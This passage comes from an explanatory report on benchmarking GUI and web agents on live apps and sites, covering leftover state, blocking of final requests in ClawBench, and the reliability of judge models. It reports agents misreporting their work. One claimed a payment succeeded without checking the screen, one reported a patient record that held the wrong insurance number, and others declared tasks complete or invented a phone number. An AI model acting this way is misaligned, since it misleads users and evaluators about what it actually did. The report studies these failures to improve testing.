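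*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how leftovers from an earlier attempt affect coding agents. It collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. Five other agents then received the same request, starting either from a clean state or from what the first agent had left, with no mention of the earlier attempt. On DeepSWE, a set of code-repository tasks, starting from the leftovers lowered the agents' success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points and reversed their ranking. Depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start in 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs. The agents tended to accept the existing work without checking it against the request.

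The drop would probably be smaller on a live app. Li and colleagues chose leftovers that looked finished, all from failed attempts at the same task, whereas most leftovers on a shared phone come from other tasks. But a GUI agent can also leave a failed attempt that looks finished, such as a basket with the right pizza but the wrong address at checkout.

Inverse tasks also miss the other changes agents make, because they undo only the change that an agent was supposed to make. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, including software for dental practices. The researchers gave each run a fresh virtual machine and compared files and databases before and after. With instructions written by experts, the share of runs that ended in what the researchers call an unsafe side effect ranged from 0% to 35.7%, depending on the agent. In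 one of these runs, the agent reported adding a new patient but had saved the wrong insurance number.

The figures also include wrong answers, so not all of these runs left a lasting change. GPT-5.4 had no side effects, but it completed only one of the 28 tasks, so it had few opportunities to damage anything. The differences between agents still matter on a live app, because the server's data cannot be reset. Unfollowing Jay Chou does not unfollow another singer the agent followed by mistake, so an agent's score can depend on which agent used the account before it.

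### Why is a reset after each round not enough?

Wu and colleagues run the inverse tasks only after a whole round, so earlier tasks in a round can still affect later ones. Suppose a round has 25 tasks in Pinduoduo, and the tenth is to turn on senior mode. An agent that succeeds does the remaining 15 tasks in the senior layout, while an agent that fails does them in the ordinary one, so the successful agent gets a harder test if the senior layout is harder to use.

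Resetting after every task would prevent this, but it takes time even when researchers control the servers. According to *Let's Think in Two Steps*, running all 910 VisualWebArena tasks took 2 days and 20 hours without resets between tasks and 3 days and 18.5 hours with them, a difference of about a minute and a half per task. New software that runs five copies of the websites at once cut the average to 50 seconds per task, including the reset. Testers can't do this with a live app like Pinduoduo because they can't copy its servers.

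Another option is to control the order of the tasks. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) presents software for running several web benchmarks, including VisualWebArena and its predecessor WebArena. For these two, a list of dependencies sets which tasks must run before others, so that one task doesn't interfere with the next. The software also restores the websites before testing another agent. But the dependencies limit it to two to four tasks at once, when a laptop could otherwise handle up to 20. *Surfer 2* (2025) still lists leftovers from previous runs among the difficulties in reproducing WebArena results.

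### Should a GUI agent prepare the test?

In MobileBench-OL, UI-TARS-1.5 resets the apps and is also one of the agents tested, with the highest success rate in four of the five parts. This looks circular, because if GUI agents were reliable enough to restore the apps, there would be less need to test them.

Resets are much easier for an agent than the test tasks, which makes the problem smaller than it seems. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61% of the Base tasks, where it had to work out the steps itself, but 97% of the Base resets, which come with directions to each button. An agent that often fails the tasks can therefore still be good enough to do the resets that prepare them.

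The remaining failures may not affect all agents equally, though. If UI-TARS-1.5 can't operate a switch, it won't change that setting when it is tested, so there will be nothing to undo. If another agent changes the setting, UI-TARS-1.5 won't be able to restore it, and that agent will start its next round from the wrong state because it did better in the last one.

Using a different agent for the resets would help only if it had different weaknesses. A script like those in UINavBench doesn't share the weaknesses of any tested model, but it can fail when the app's developer moves a button or shows a pop-up.

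In either case, a person or a program has to check that the reset worked. Wu and colleagues' checking program is close to human judgement but not perfect. In the Noise-Robust part, the program passed 62 of the 65 resets and people passed 60, so the program passed at least two that people judged to have failed.

### How can testers limit the effect of leftovers?

The most direct protection is to check the state before each run. For the pizza task, a person or program can look at the basket, the saved addresses and the current orders, and repeat the reset if something is wrong. If the second reset had the same chance of success as the first, the 14 failures per round would fall to less than one on average. But whatever stopped the first reset may also stop the second, and the tester then has to postpone the run or record that it began in the wrong state. A check also misses any problem the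 tester did not think to look for.

Shuffling tasks keeps the same ones from always following a disruptive task. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) shuffles the tasks in each round and saves the seed so that every agent gets the same order. A task never reappears within eight places of its last appearance. But with only one shuffled order, senior mode still affects whichever tasks follow it. Using several orders would spread the effect across the list but not remove it.

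Testers can also give each task its own item, as Chen and colleagues did, so that a subscription left over from one task doesn't complete another. This works well for channels, songs and search terms, but not for a single setting such as Pinduoduo's senior mode. Repeated runs also need new items. Testing 12 agents three times each would take 36 channels for a single subscription task, and some channels are harder to find than others.

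Using a new account for every round avoids whatever earlier agents left on the old one. But 36 rounds in 80 apps could require 2,880 registrations, and new accounts differ from used ones, for example by getting a welcome discount on the first pizza. A new account also can't undo a message that someone has read or a play that a streaming service has counted. Testers have to leave out tasks with such actions or block the final request before it reaches the company.

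## How can purchases, bookings and messages be tested without making them?

An agent that orders a pizza spends money, and an agent that books a hotel room keeps someone else from booking it. To avoid effects they can't undo, testers can leave such tasks out, tell the agent to stop before the last step, have a person ready to abort the run, or let the agent submit the order and use software to block it before it reaches the company.

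### Leaving out the last step

Many tests on live websites leave out purchases, bookings and messages. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with nine others. Three of the nine use live sites, and in all three the agent only looks things up. An agent can do well on such a test without copying an address into a form or choosing a delivery time.

A tester can tell the agent to fill the basket and the checkout form but not place the order. This still tests most of the task. However, an agent that ignores the instruction could make a real purchase, and failure to follow instructions is one of the things a test should detect.

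A test that tells agents to stop at the final confirmation step also can't show whether they would have submitted, and agents often don't. In ClawBench, six of the eight models had many failed runs that reached this step and ended without submitting anything. Such a test would have passed any of those runs where the form was correct.

If a person watches the run, the agent can work under its normal instructions. But the person has to stop the agent before it presses the order button, because the browser sends the order a fraction of a second after the press. So this method also doesn't show whether the agent would have pressed the button.

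Pressing "stop" may also fail to stop the action. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), someone interrupted a 30-second command in a harness, the software that connects a model to the tools it uses. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and had its full effect.

### What a browser sends when someone books a room

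Final-request interception, the method ClawBench uses, lets the agent press the button and blocks the request that would commit the order.

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, a standard format for messages. The browser sends a request and the company's server answers it. Each request has a method and an address. The method GET usually retrieves something, such as a page or a picture, while POST usually sends data for the server to act on. This data is in the request's body, also called the payload.

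Suppose the task is to book a double room with breakfast for two people, from 14 to 16 August. When a person completes the form and presses "Book", the browser might send a POST request to an address ending in /api/bookings. The table compares what that request could contain with the request from an agent that chose the wrong departure date.

| Field | Person's request | Agent's request |
|---|---|---|
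| check_in | 14 August | 14 August |
| check_out | 16 August | 17 August |
| guests | 2 | 2 |
| rate_id | 4417 | 4417 |
| guest_name | Alex Green | Alex Green |

A tester could write a rule that blocks any POST request to that address if it contains these five fields. The rule would stop both requests, because it checks that a date is present, not that it is correct. The success check then compares the saved contents with the task and finds the extra night.

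The difficulty is finding the right request among all the others. People took about four and a half minutes per ClawBench task, and the browser sent a median of 777 requests in that time.

### How ClawBench blocks the final request

ClawBench appeared in April 2026, with a revised version in July. Its 153 tasks on 144 live websites include buying groceries, applying for jobs and booking appointments.

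For each task, a person first does the whole job in the test browser and marks the request that would commit it. A rule for that request records its method, a pattern for its address, and the fields it must contain. The rule uses a pattern because parts of the address, such as an order number, can change from run to run.

While an agent does the task, a browser extension records its actions and takes screenshots. A monitoring server uses Chrome's developer interface to compare outgoing requests with the rule. Page loads, searches, logins and form checks go through to the real site. If a request matches the rule, the server saves the request's contents and blocks it.

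Every run starts with a clean browser and a new email address. The agent has 30 minutes and gets the details of a fictional user, Alex Green, including a fake credit card. Under its instructions, it has full authority to act for the user and must not ask for confirmation. It gets no credit for checking with the user before spending money, even though that would be sensible.

Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that they couldn't make safe by blocking a single request. These include tasks with mandatory phone codes or identity checks, real payments without a safe stopping point, and chains of several irreversible steps. For example, if a task required sending five messages, blocking the fifth would still let the first four go out.

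The paper reports that the software blocked the marked request in the human runs of all 153 tasks and never blocked ordinary navigation traffic. People marked the requests during these same runs, so the result shows that the rules work along the route the person took, but an agent may take a different one.

### Payments work differently

The documentation for NAIL Group's *ClawBench* describes an exception for tasks that require a payment. For these tasks, the rule for capturing requests contains a placeholder that never matches any request. The documentation's example, ordering a Pad Thai from Uber Eats, has such a placeholder, although the text beside it says that the software captures the order before it reaches the company.

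These tasks use a fake card to prevent purchases, since the company should decline it. This is weaker protection than blocking the request, because an agent could place a real order without the card if a shop lets customers pay on delivery or at the counter.

A placeholder also can't have blocked anything in the human runs, unless those runs used different rules. The paper's appendix gives a narrower description of the validation, in which the software blocked every marked request that the person's run *reached*.

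The results also show that ClawBench depends less on blocking than its description suggests. The software blocked a final request in 111 of the eight models' 1,224 runs, but the published success rates add up to 215 successful runs. At least 104 runs therefore passed without a blocked request. A judge model passed these runs, which means an AI model read the record of each run and decided that the task was done.

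### What the eight models scored

The table gives the scores from the revised paper of July 2026, all obtained with a harness called OpenClaw. The last column is the total cost of all 153 runs divided by the number that passed.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | $22.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | $3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | $2.65 |
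| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | $8.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | $9.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | $34.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | $29.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | $3.37 |

No model completed 68 of the tasks, and no task was easy enough for all eight.

GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of how well it fills in forms. Its median number of web requests per run was zero, so the browser loaded no pages in at least half of its runs. With a different harness, Hermes, it scored 25.5% on the same tasks, and Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 33.3% to 56.9%. NAIL Group published these figures in May 2026, along with the best result on the original tasks, 61.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

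Some failures may come from the interception itself. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the shop Soko Glam. It had put both in the basket and was typing the street address when the run ended. The shop's page had sent a preliminary request, with the address still empty, that matched the rule for intercepting the final request.

Zhang and colleagues present this case as an agent failing to commit to the purchase. But according to NAIL Group's documentation, the software stops the agent as soon as a request matches. If it already worked that way in this run, the test stopped the agent in the middle of a word and then failed it for not finishing.

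### Can the judge be trusted?

The judge model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models being tested. It compared each agent's run with the person's run, using the video, screenshots, web traffic, actions and messages, and the blocked request if there was one.

To check the judge for errors, Zhang and colleagues had people assess every run of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judge agreed with them on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how many runs both the judge and the people counted as successes.

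| | Judge passed | People passed | Both passed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 53 | 47 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 23 |

The judge passed two fewer Sonnet 4.6 runs than people did, so it did not favour that model overall. Its 85% agreement with people on GPT-5.4 is much worse than it sounds, because a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them 91.5% of the time. Assuming that the judge and the people saw the same runs, they agreed only on runs that both marked as failures.

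GPT-5.4's total is still about right because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But the judge's verdicts don't reliably show which tasks GPT-5.4 can do.

Individual verdicts can also seem inconsistent. The judge faulted Sonnet 4.6 for choosing one box of 20 McNuggets when the task called for two boxes of ten, but passed a run on the charity site Make-A-Wish in which the agent had made up a phone number.

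Under the judge's instructions, an agent passes if a site demands a phone number during registration and the agent has done everything up to that point, but it fails if a CAPTCHA stops it. Zhang and colleagues looked at 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found a bot check in eight of them.

*Back to Basics* (2026) instead removes tasks on sites that block the tester's network. This removed 20 of 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, one of the look-up benchmarks, and raised the agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. The effect on ClawBench could be larger, because sites have more reason to check visitors who register or buy something.

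### The second task set

In May 2026, NAIL Group added a second set of tasks, V2, and a scoring method that relies more on the blocked request. V2 has 130 tasks on 63 platforms, according to the leaderboard of TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*.

An agent now has to pass two stages. First, its final request must match the rule. Then a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decides whether the contents of that request fulfil the instruction. Under the lenient standard, the request passes if nothing in it contradicts the task. Under the strict standard, anything ambiguous counts as a failure.

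These are the top four models in NAIL Group's results as of 20 May 2026, all with the Hermes harness.

| Model | Request matched | Passed, lenient | Passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The first stage is easy to repeat because a program applies the same rule to every run. The second stage's result depends heavily on the standard. When NAIL Group first published V2 results on 11 May, GLM-5.1 scored 18.5%. Nine days later it scored 34.6% under the new lenient standard, although its share of matching requests had not changed.

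The gap between the standards probably arises because some requests contain too little information. In the hotel example, the request contains the number 4417 and not the words "double room with breakfast", so someone who sees only the request can't tell whether 4417 is the right room. The request passes under the lenient standard and fails under the strict one, whether or not the room is right. An advantage of the original method is that the screenshots could show whether it is.

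DeepSeek V4 Pro is again both the judge and one of the models being judged. It ranked fourth under both standards, so any favouritism towards itself did not put it first.

### What still reaches the company

Blocking the last request does not undo any changes made by earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server. Nearly all were advertising and tracking, security checks, or requests that only fetched data. They found no irreversible actions among the 464 requests they picked out for containing words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment".

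Some of the remaining requests still changed the live sites. About 0.7% involved logging in or registering. In a task on the scheduling site Doodle, for example, Qwen 3.5 created a real account and then tried to send a meeting poll, which the software blocked. On a ticket site, putting seats in the basket could also keep other people from buying them for several minutes.

The block may not always work. In one successful run, Qwen 3.5 requested car insurance quotes on the comparison site Insurify, and the marked request matched the rule. The page with the quotes then appeared, although blocking the request should have prevented that. Either the quotes came through another request or the marked one reached the company.

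A rule can also stop working when a site changes. If the hotel's developers move bookings from /api/bookings to /api/reservations, the old rule no longer matches and the agent books a real room. The same can happen if the site has a second way to book, such as a "Book again" button that sends a different request.

Tests on websites that researchers host themselves have a milder version of this problem. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent can bring a site into the correct state without sending the request that a success check expects. The agent then unfairly loses a point. On a live site, the tester may also have to pay for the room. Repeating the human run shortly before each round of tests would catch many changed addresses, but not a second route that the person didn't take.

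### After the button, and on the phone

Interception ends the run before the order is completed, so the test misses any failure after that point. The card may be declined, the room may no longer be available, or the page may freeze and lead the agent to press the button twice.

Agents can also fail at the final step. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked "Pay" and, without looking at the page again, reported seeing a message that the payment was complete. The browser still showed the payment form. A test that stopped at the click could have counted this run as a success.

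The method is also harder to use on phones. In a browser, the developer interface shows requests before the browser encrypts them. Phone apps generally have no such interface, so a tester has to send the phone's traffic through a proxy, a program that decrypts each request, inspects it and passes it on.

This works only if the app accepts the proxy's certificate, the digital credential that normally proves a server's identity. Since Android 7, apps by default ignore certificates that the phone's owner has added. Some apps go further and accept only certificates chosen by their developer (certificate pinning). Testers can sometimes get around these protections by modifying the phone or the app, but that may trigger the same integrity checks that keep apps from running on emulators.

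Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ClawBench has too few tasks that exist only on phones. If a delivery company has a website as well as an app, the tester can block a pizza order on the website. If it has only an app, the software that carries out the agent's taps could hold back the tap on "Place order". The tester would then know that the agent had tried to order, but would have to judge from the last screenshots whether the pizza, address and price were right.

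## Who decides whether a task succeeded, and at what cost?

When an agent uses a closed phone app, a person, a program or a judge model usually has to decide from a recording of its screens and actions whether it completed the task, such as ordering a pizza. People take a long time to do this and make more mistakes than one might expect. Programs and judge models are much cheaper, but their mistakes can shift an agent's score by several percentage points.

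### The work people do

Besides preparing the accounts, people watch every AndroidDaily run. They step in if the phone's screen turns off or the system interrupts the run, and they can stop an agent that is about to do something irreversible, but they don't help it with the task. Sui and colleagues also had people review 879 recordings in three rounds to find out how reliable their automatic judge was.

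Careful human judging took about 47 minutes of work per recording in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,019 recordings of agents on websites, phones and desktop computers to test judge models. Three people independently read each recording in full, including every screenshot. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers went through the recording together and settled the verdict. The total was about 800 hours, including a second check of the hardest cases.

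Judging all 4,200 runs from AndroidDaily's 12 agents would take about 3,300 hours at 47 minutes each, more than the 2,800 hours it could take to watch them. The actual judging time would probably be lower, because some of Sun and colleagues' recordings are desktop runs of up to 100 steps, while AndroidDaily's runs stop at 60.

Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers at least $0.50 per step to label MobileBench-OL. If a step means one action in a recording, one demonstration of each of the benchmark's 770 distinct tasks, excluding the Noise-Robust repeats, would cost about $2,650. But the team collected at least five recordings per task, some of them from an agent, and also needed experts to write and correct the success rules.

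Somebody has to watch every AndroidDaily run anyway, so that person could also note whether it succeeded. But they would have to notice a wrong portion size or a missed price limit during the run, and nobody could revise the verdict later without going back to the recording. An automatic judge therefore saves people from reviewing recordings, but someone still has to watch each run as it is recorded.

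### Rules about what appears on the screen

Rules about screen elements and taps, like those in MobileBench-OL, are the most predictable automatic way to judge whether a task succeeded. One task in the benchmark is to find the subway route from South Railway Station to Fengtai Station in the map app Amap. The rule for this task looks for a screen that meets several conditions at once.

| Condition in the rule | Meaning |
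|---|---|
| Text contains "Public Transportation", and "selected" is true | The agent has chosen the public transport tab |
| Package contains "map" | The tab belongs to the map app |
| Text contains "South Railway Station", and the resource ID contains "summary_start" | This station is in the field for the starting point |
| Text contains "Fengtai Station", and the resource ID contains "summary_end" | This station is in the field for the destination |

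The resource ID is the internal name the app's developer gave an element. Without it, the rule would also pass an agent that swapped the two stations. The rule doesn't depend on how the agent reached the screen, so an agent can type the names, pick them from a list or correct a mistake. It also doesn't check that the route goes by subway, so a bus route could pass.

Other rules check where the agent tapped. A rule for opening "My Favorites" in the video app Bilibili finds the element with that text and checks whether the tap fell inside the larger element around it, since tapping the star icon next to the words opens the same page. The rule can't use fixed coordinates because the button may move.

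Experts write each rule from a recording of a person completing the task. A program then applies the rule to several more recordings, and the experts correct the rule wherever they disagree with the result. The agent must also declare the task complete to pass, so an agent that meets every condition but continues until it runs out of steps gets no credit.

People checked the program's verdicts on all 1,080 runs by the agent UI-TARS-1.5 and agreed with 97.5% of them. The program wrongly failed 22 runs and wrongly passed five, so the agent's success rate was 49.9% by the program's verdicts and 51.5% by human judgment.

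This test may overstate how well the rules work, because UI-TARS-1.5 also produced some of the recordings that the experts used to correct them. The program could wrongly fail another agent more often, since that agent might take a valid route that nobody had seen while writing the rules. Like ClawBench's rules, these rules can also break when a developer changes something, such as the name "summary_start".

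### Matching text before asking a model

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid writing a rule for every task. Their 2024 method for SPA-Bench has two stages for single-app tasks.

In the first stage, a program searches the text in the run's screenshots for a few words that must appear at the end of a successful run. One task in the shopping app Temu is to search for gaming headsets, sort them from lowest to highest price, add one to the cart and check that it is there. The words for this task are "gaming", "headset" and "checkout". If they are missing, the run fails, and the tester doesn't have to pay for a judge model.

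If the words are there, the judge model GPT-4o makes the final decision from the screenshots and the agent's actions. This stage is needed because an agent could skip the sorting and still end up with a headset in its cart.

When a task uses several apps, a model divides it into one subtask per app, and a person reviews the division. After the run, another model divides the recording in the same way. The judge then checks the subtasks in order and stops at the first failure.

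Chen and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts and reported F1 scores. F1 combines correct passes with *false passes* (failed runs that the judge passes) and *false fails* (successful runs that it fails).

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

A judge that makes no mistakes scores 1. The formula leaves out failures that the judge correctly identifies, so the many obvious failures that weak agents produce don't raise the score. The method scored 0.926 on single-app English tasks, 0.884 on single-app Chinese tasks and 0.845 on tasks across several apps.

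### Judging against written guidelines

Many AndroidDaily tasks are too open-ended to check against a list of words. One asks for a recently popular TV show to binge-watch, and many shows would qualify. Sui and colleagues therefore use a method they call GRADE, in which they write a guideline for each task and a judge model compares the recording with it.

Each guideline has three parts. The obligations list what the agent must do, however it completes the task. The quality criteria apply to anything it creates, such as a summary or a video. The prohibitions list what it must not do. If the pizza task asked the agent to stop at the checkout, the obligations would include a margherita, the home address and a total of at most $20, and placing the order would be prohibited.

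The judge first goes through the recording one screen at a time. At each step, it records in a running memory anything that bears on the guideline, such as a price, a chosen item or an obstacle. The memory is needed because the evidence may be visible only briefly. For example, a comparison of delivery fees may appear halfway through the run and never again.

The judge then checks the collected evidence against each part of the guideline. A final step combines the results under fixed rules. A run can fail because the agent never overcame an obstacle, even if the agent seems to have met the obligations.

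GRADE agreed with human reviewers on 87.37% of the 879 recordings they had reviewed. Using only the collected evidence, without the separate check against the guideline, it agreed on 84.76%. The check mainly reduced false passes, from 106 to 86.

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE: pass | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE: fail | 25 | 580 |

As with GPT-5.4's runs on ClawBench, the accuracy figure makes the judge look better than it is, because a judge that failed every run would have been right 75.8% of the time. Of the 274 runs that GRADE passed, people judged 86 (31%) to be failures. Its F1 score, calculated from the table, is 0.77, well below the scores for SPA-Bench, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and agents were different.

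### Changing the judge model

Sui and colleagues tested five judge models on the same recordings, using the same guidelines and procedure. People judged 24.2% of these runs successful.

| Judge model | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.37% | 86 | 25 | 31.2% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 84.19% | 121 | 18 | 35.9% |
| Seed1.8 | 83.73% | 105 | 38 | 31.9% |
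| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.55% | 151 | 20 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.64% | 279 | 23 | 53.4% |

All five would overstate the success rate, and GPT-4o would more than double it. They differ much more in false passes than in false fails. Sui and colleagues attribute most false passes to the model overlooking a small detail, such as a wrong item or an unmet condition.

Scores from different judge models are therefore hard to compare, even when the guidelines are identical. The same runs would score 22 points higher at a lab that used GPT-4o as the judge than at one that used Gemini 3 Pro.

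Four of these judge models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were also tested as agents. The table combines all the agents' runs, so it doesn't show whether a judge was more lenient with its own runs.

### People miss the same details

Sui and colleagues picked 100 recordings that were hard to judge from the screen and showed them to five non-experts. The five matched the expert verdict in 49% to 60% of cases without the guidelines and in 56% to 67% with them. GRADE matched it in 72% without the guidelines and 73% with them.

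The non-experts agreed with each other more than they agreed with the experts. Without the guidelines, any two of them gave the same verdict in 68% to 82% of cases. Having more non-experts vote may therefore not help much, because they tend to overlook the same things. The guidelines brought their verdicts closer to the experts' but slightly reduced their agreement with each other, from an average of 74% to 70%.

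Some disagreements also come from different ideas of success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and gets it through another. People may differ on whether this is acceptable.

Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their trained annotators reached only 0.53 to 0.57 with each other on whether a web task had succeeded. The researchers' own automated judge, the Universal Verifier, reached 0.58 with the annotators' combined verdict. This is about as high as the agreement between annotators, which is itself fairly low.

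### What misleads a judge model?

Sun and colleagues tested 27 judge models on their 1,019 recordings. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 especially hard recordings, its accuracy was 69.7%, no better than marking every run as a failure. Phone recordings were the easiest to judge and Windows recordings the hardest.

Passing an incomplete task was the most common mistake for every judge model and made up two-thirds of all mistakes, probably because the judges rely heavily on what the agent writes. In the standard set-up, each judge received the agent's reasoning and actions as text, along with the last five screenshots. Removing the text changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Showing three final screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point.

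The judge is likely to pass a failed run that ends with a confident report of success. Testers could withhold the agent's reasoning and show the judge only the actions and screenshots. Doing so lowered the judge's accuracy by just 1.8 points, but Sun and colleagues recommend keeping all the text because it helps on average.

Rosset and colleagues put more weight on the screenshots. Their Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, then searches the whole recording for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. On 140 recordings, it passed 1% of the runs that human reviewers had marked as failures. An older judge from the web benchmark WebVoyager passed 45% of those runs.

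These findings don't necessarily conflict. Sun and colleagues changed how many screenshots a model received at once, and a model can receive a screenshot without examining it closely. The Universal Verifier makes the model look for particular evidence. But Rosset and colleagues credit about half of their improvement to better criteria, so the search for screenshots can't explain all of it.

The Universal Verifier is so strict that it also failed 32% of the runs that people had passed. With these error rates, an agent that completes 60% of its tasks would score about 41%.

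Sometimes the recording doesn't contain the evidence. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, traces many of its judge's mistakes to windows that cover each other. The judge could pass a run because another window hid the problem, or fail it because the agent had minimised the window showing the correct result. The same can happen on a phone if a message such as "Order placed" disappears before the next screenshot.

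Long recordings also cause technical problems. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asked judge models to assess every step of runs with up to hundreds of screenshots. A single request could be 500 MB, and the researchers got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

### What an automatic verdict costs

Judging all 1,019 recordings once cost Sun and colleagues about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or roughly 10 and 4 cents per recording. At $20 an hour, the 47 minutes of human work would cost about $16. GRADE probably costs more than 10 cents per run because it examines every screen, but it would have to cost about 150 times that to match the price of careful human judging.

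Despite the savings, a single verdict can be unreliable. When Sun and colleagues gave a judge the same recordings again, with the usual randomness in its answers, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Building a good judge also takes labour. The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions, which an expert developed over three weeks and 32 experiments. An AI agent that started with blank instructions reached about 70% of the expert version's quality in a day. When the agent started from the expert's finished version instead, it improved it.

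### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can use a formula to correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends one from medical statistics, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The formula uses two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of failed runs that it fails. The counts for GRADE give:

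- sensitivity = 188 / (188 + 25) = 88.3%
- specificity = 580 / (580 + 86) = 87.1%

The judge therefore passes 88.3% of the successful runs and 12.9% of the failed ones. If θ is the agent's true success rate, the score it receives should be:

score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives the correction:

θ = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

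Gemini 3 Flash's 62.0% on AndroidDaily becomes (0.620 + 0.871 − 1) / (0.883 + 0.871 − 1) = 0.491 / 0.754, or about 65%.

The score goes up even though GRADE made more false passes than false fails, because a strong agent has fewer failed runs that the judge could wrongly pass and more successful runs that it could wrongly fail. With GRADE's error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of about 52%. The judge's score is too low for agents above this rate and too high for agents below it.

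The correction also makes the score less certain. With 350 tasks, the original 62.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. The corrected score's margin is about 8 points, because the error rates are also estimates and dividing by 0.754 enlarges the uncertainty.

### Why does the correction fail for the weakest agent?

MAI-UI-8B had the lowest score on AndroidDaily, 9.7%. The same formula gives (0.097 + 0.871 − 1) / 0.754, or about −4%, which is impossible.

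If GRADE passed 12.9% of failed runs, an agent that completed nothing would still pass about 45 of the 350 tasks. MAI-UI-8B passed only 34. Chance could explain this difference if the agent completed nothing, but an agent that completed just 5% of the tasks should have passed about 58, and chance is unlikely to reduce that to 34. So either MAI-UI-8B completed almost none of its tasks, or GRADE wrongly passed a smaller share of its failures than of other agents' failures.

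The second explanation is more plausible because weak agents often fail in obvious ways, such as tapping the same button until they run out of steps. A stronger agent may instead reach the right checkout page with one detail wrong.

*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind MobileBench-OL, reports signs of this on a real phone. The team checked a judge model's verdicts on 118 runs by a small agent, half from before a round of training and half from after. The judge wrongly passed 4 of the 40 failed runs from before training and 4 of the 16 from after. It made no mistakes on another 30 runs where the agent had obviously failed. The numbers are small, but the judge's mistakes affected the measured gain from training. The agent's success rate rose by 41 percentage points according to human reviewers, but would have risen by only 37 according to the judge.

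Rosset and colleagues found a similar pattern with more runs when they compared the Universal Verifier with the judge built into the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web. Of the runs that the Universal Verifier marked as failures, the benchmark's judge passed 23% for Fara-7B, a small model, and 49% for GPT-5. The rate was also higher for GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. The Universal Verifier makes mistakes too, so these are not exact error rates.

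If GRADE is also more lenient with strong agents, the corrected 65% for Gemini 3 Flash is too high. The next table shows how this figure changes with the share of failed runs that the judge wrongly passes, with sensitivity held at 88.3%.

| Agent | Score from GRADE | Corrected, 5% wrongly passed | Corrected, 12.9% wrongly passed | Corrected, 25% wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 68% | 65% | 58% |
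| Seed1.8 | 46.3% | 50% | 44% | 34% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9.7% | 6% | −4% | −24% |

The correction can thus raise or lower Gemini 3 Flash's score, depending on a rate that can't be calculated from the combined counts. It can also change the rankings. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 58.6% becomes 61% if the judge wrongly passed 12.9% of its failures. If the judge wrongly passed 25% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures, the two agents would swap places.

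Correcting every agent's score with the same error rates can never change their order, because the same linear formula adjusts every score. The correction therefore can't reveal that the judge favoured one agent, however rigorous it looks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test with biology questions in which sharing the error rates made the better of two models look clearly worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates for each model before deciding whether to share them.

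### Which recordings should people check?

People should check some recordings from every agent in a comparison. Checking 60 runs by one agent and applying the result to the other 11 would repeat the problem with MAI-UI-8B.

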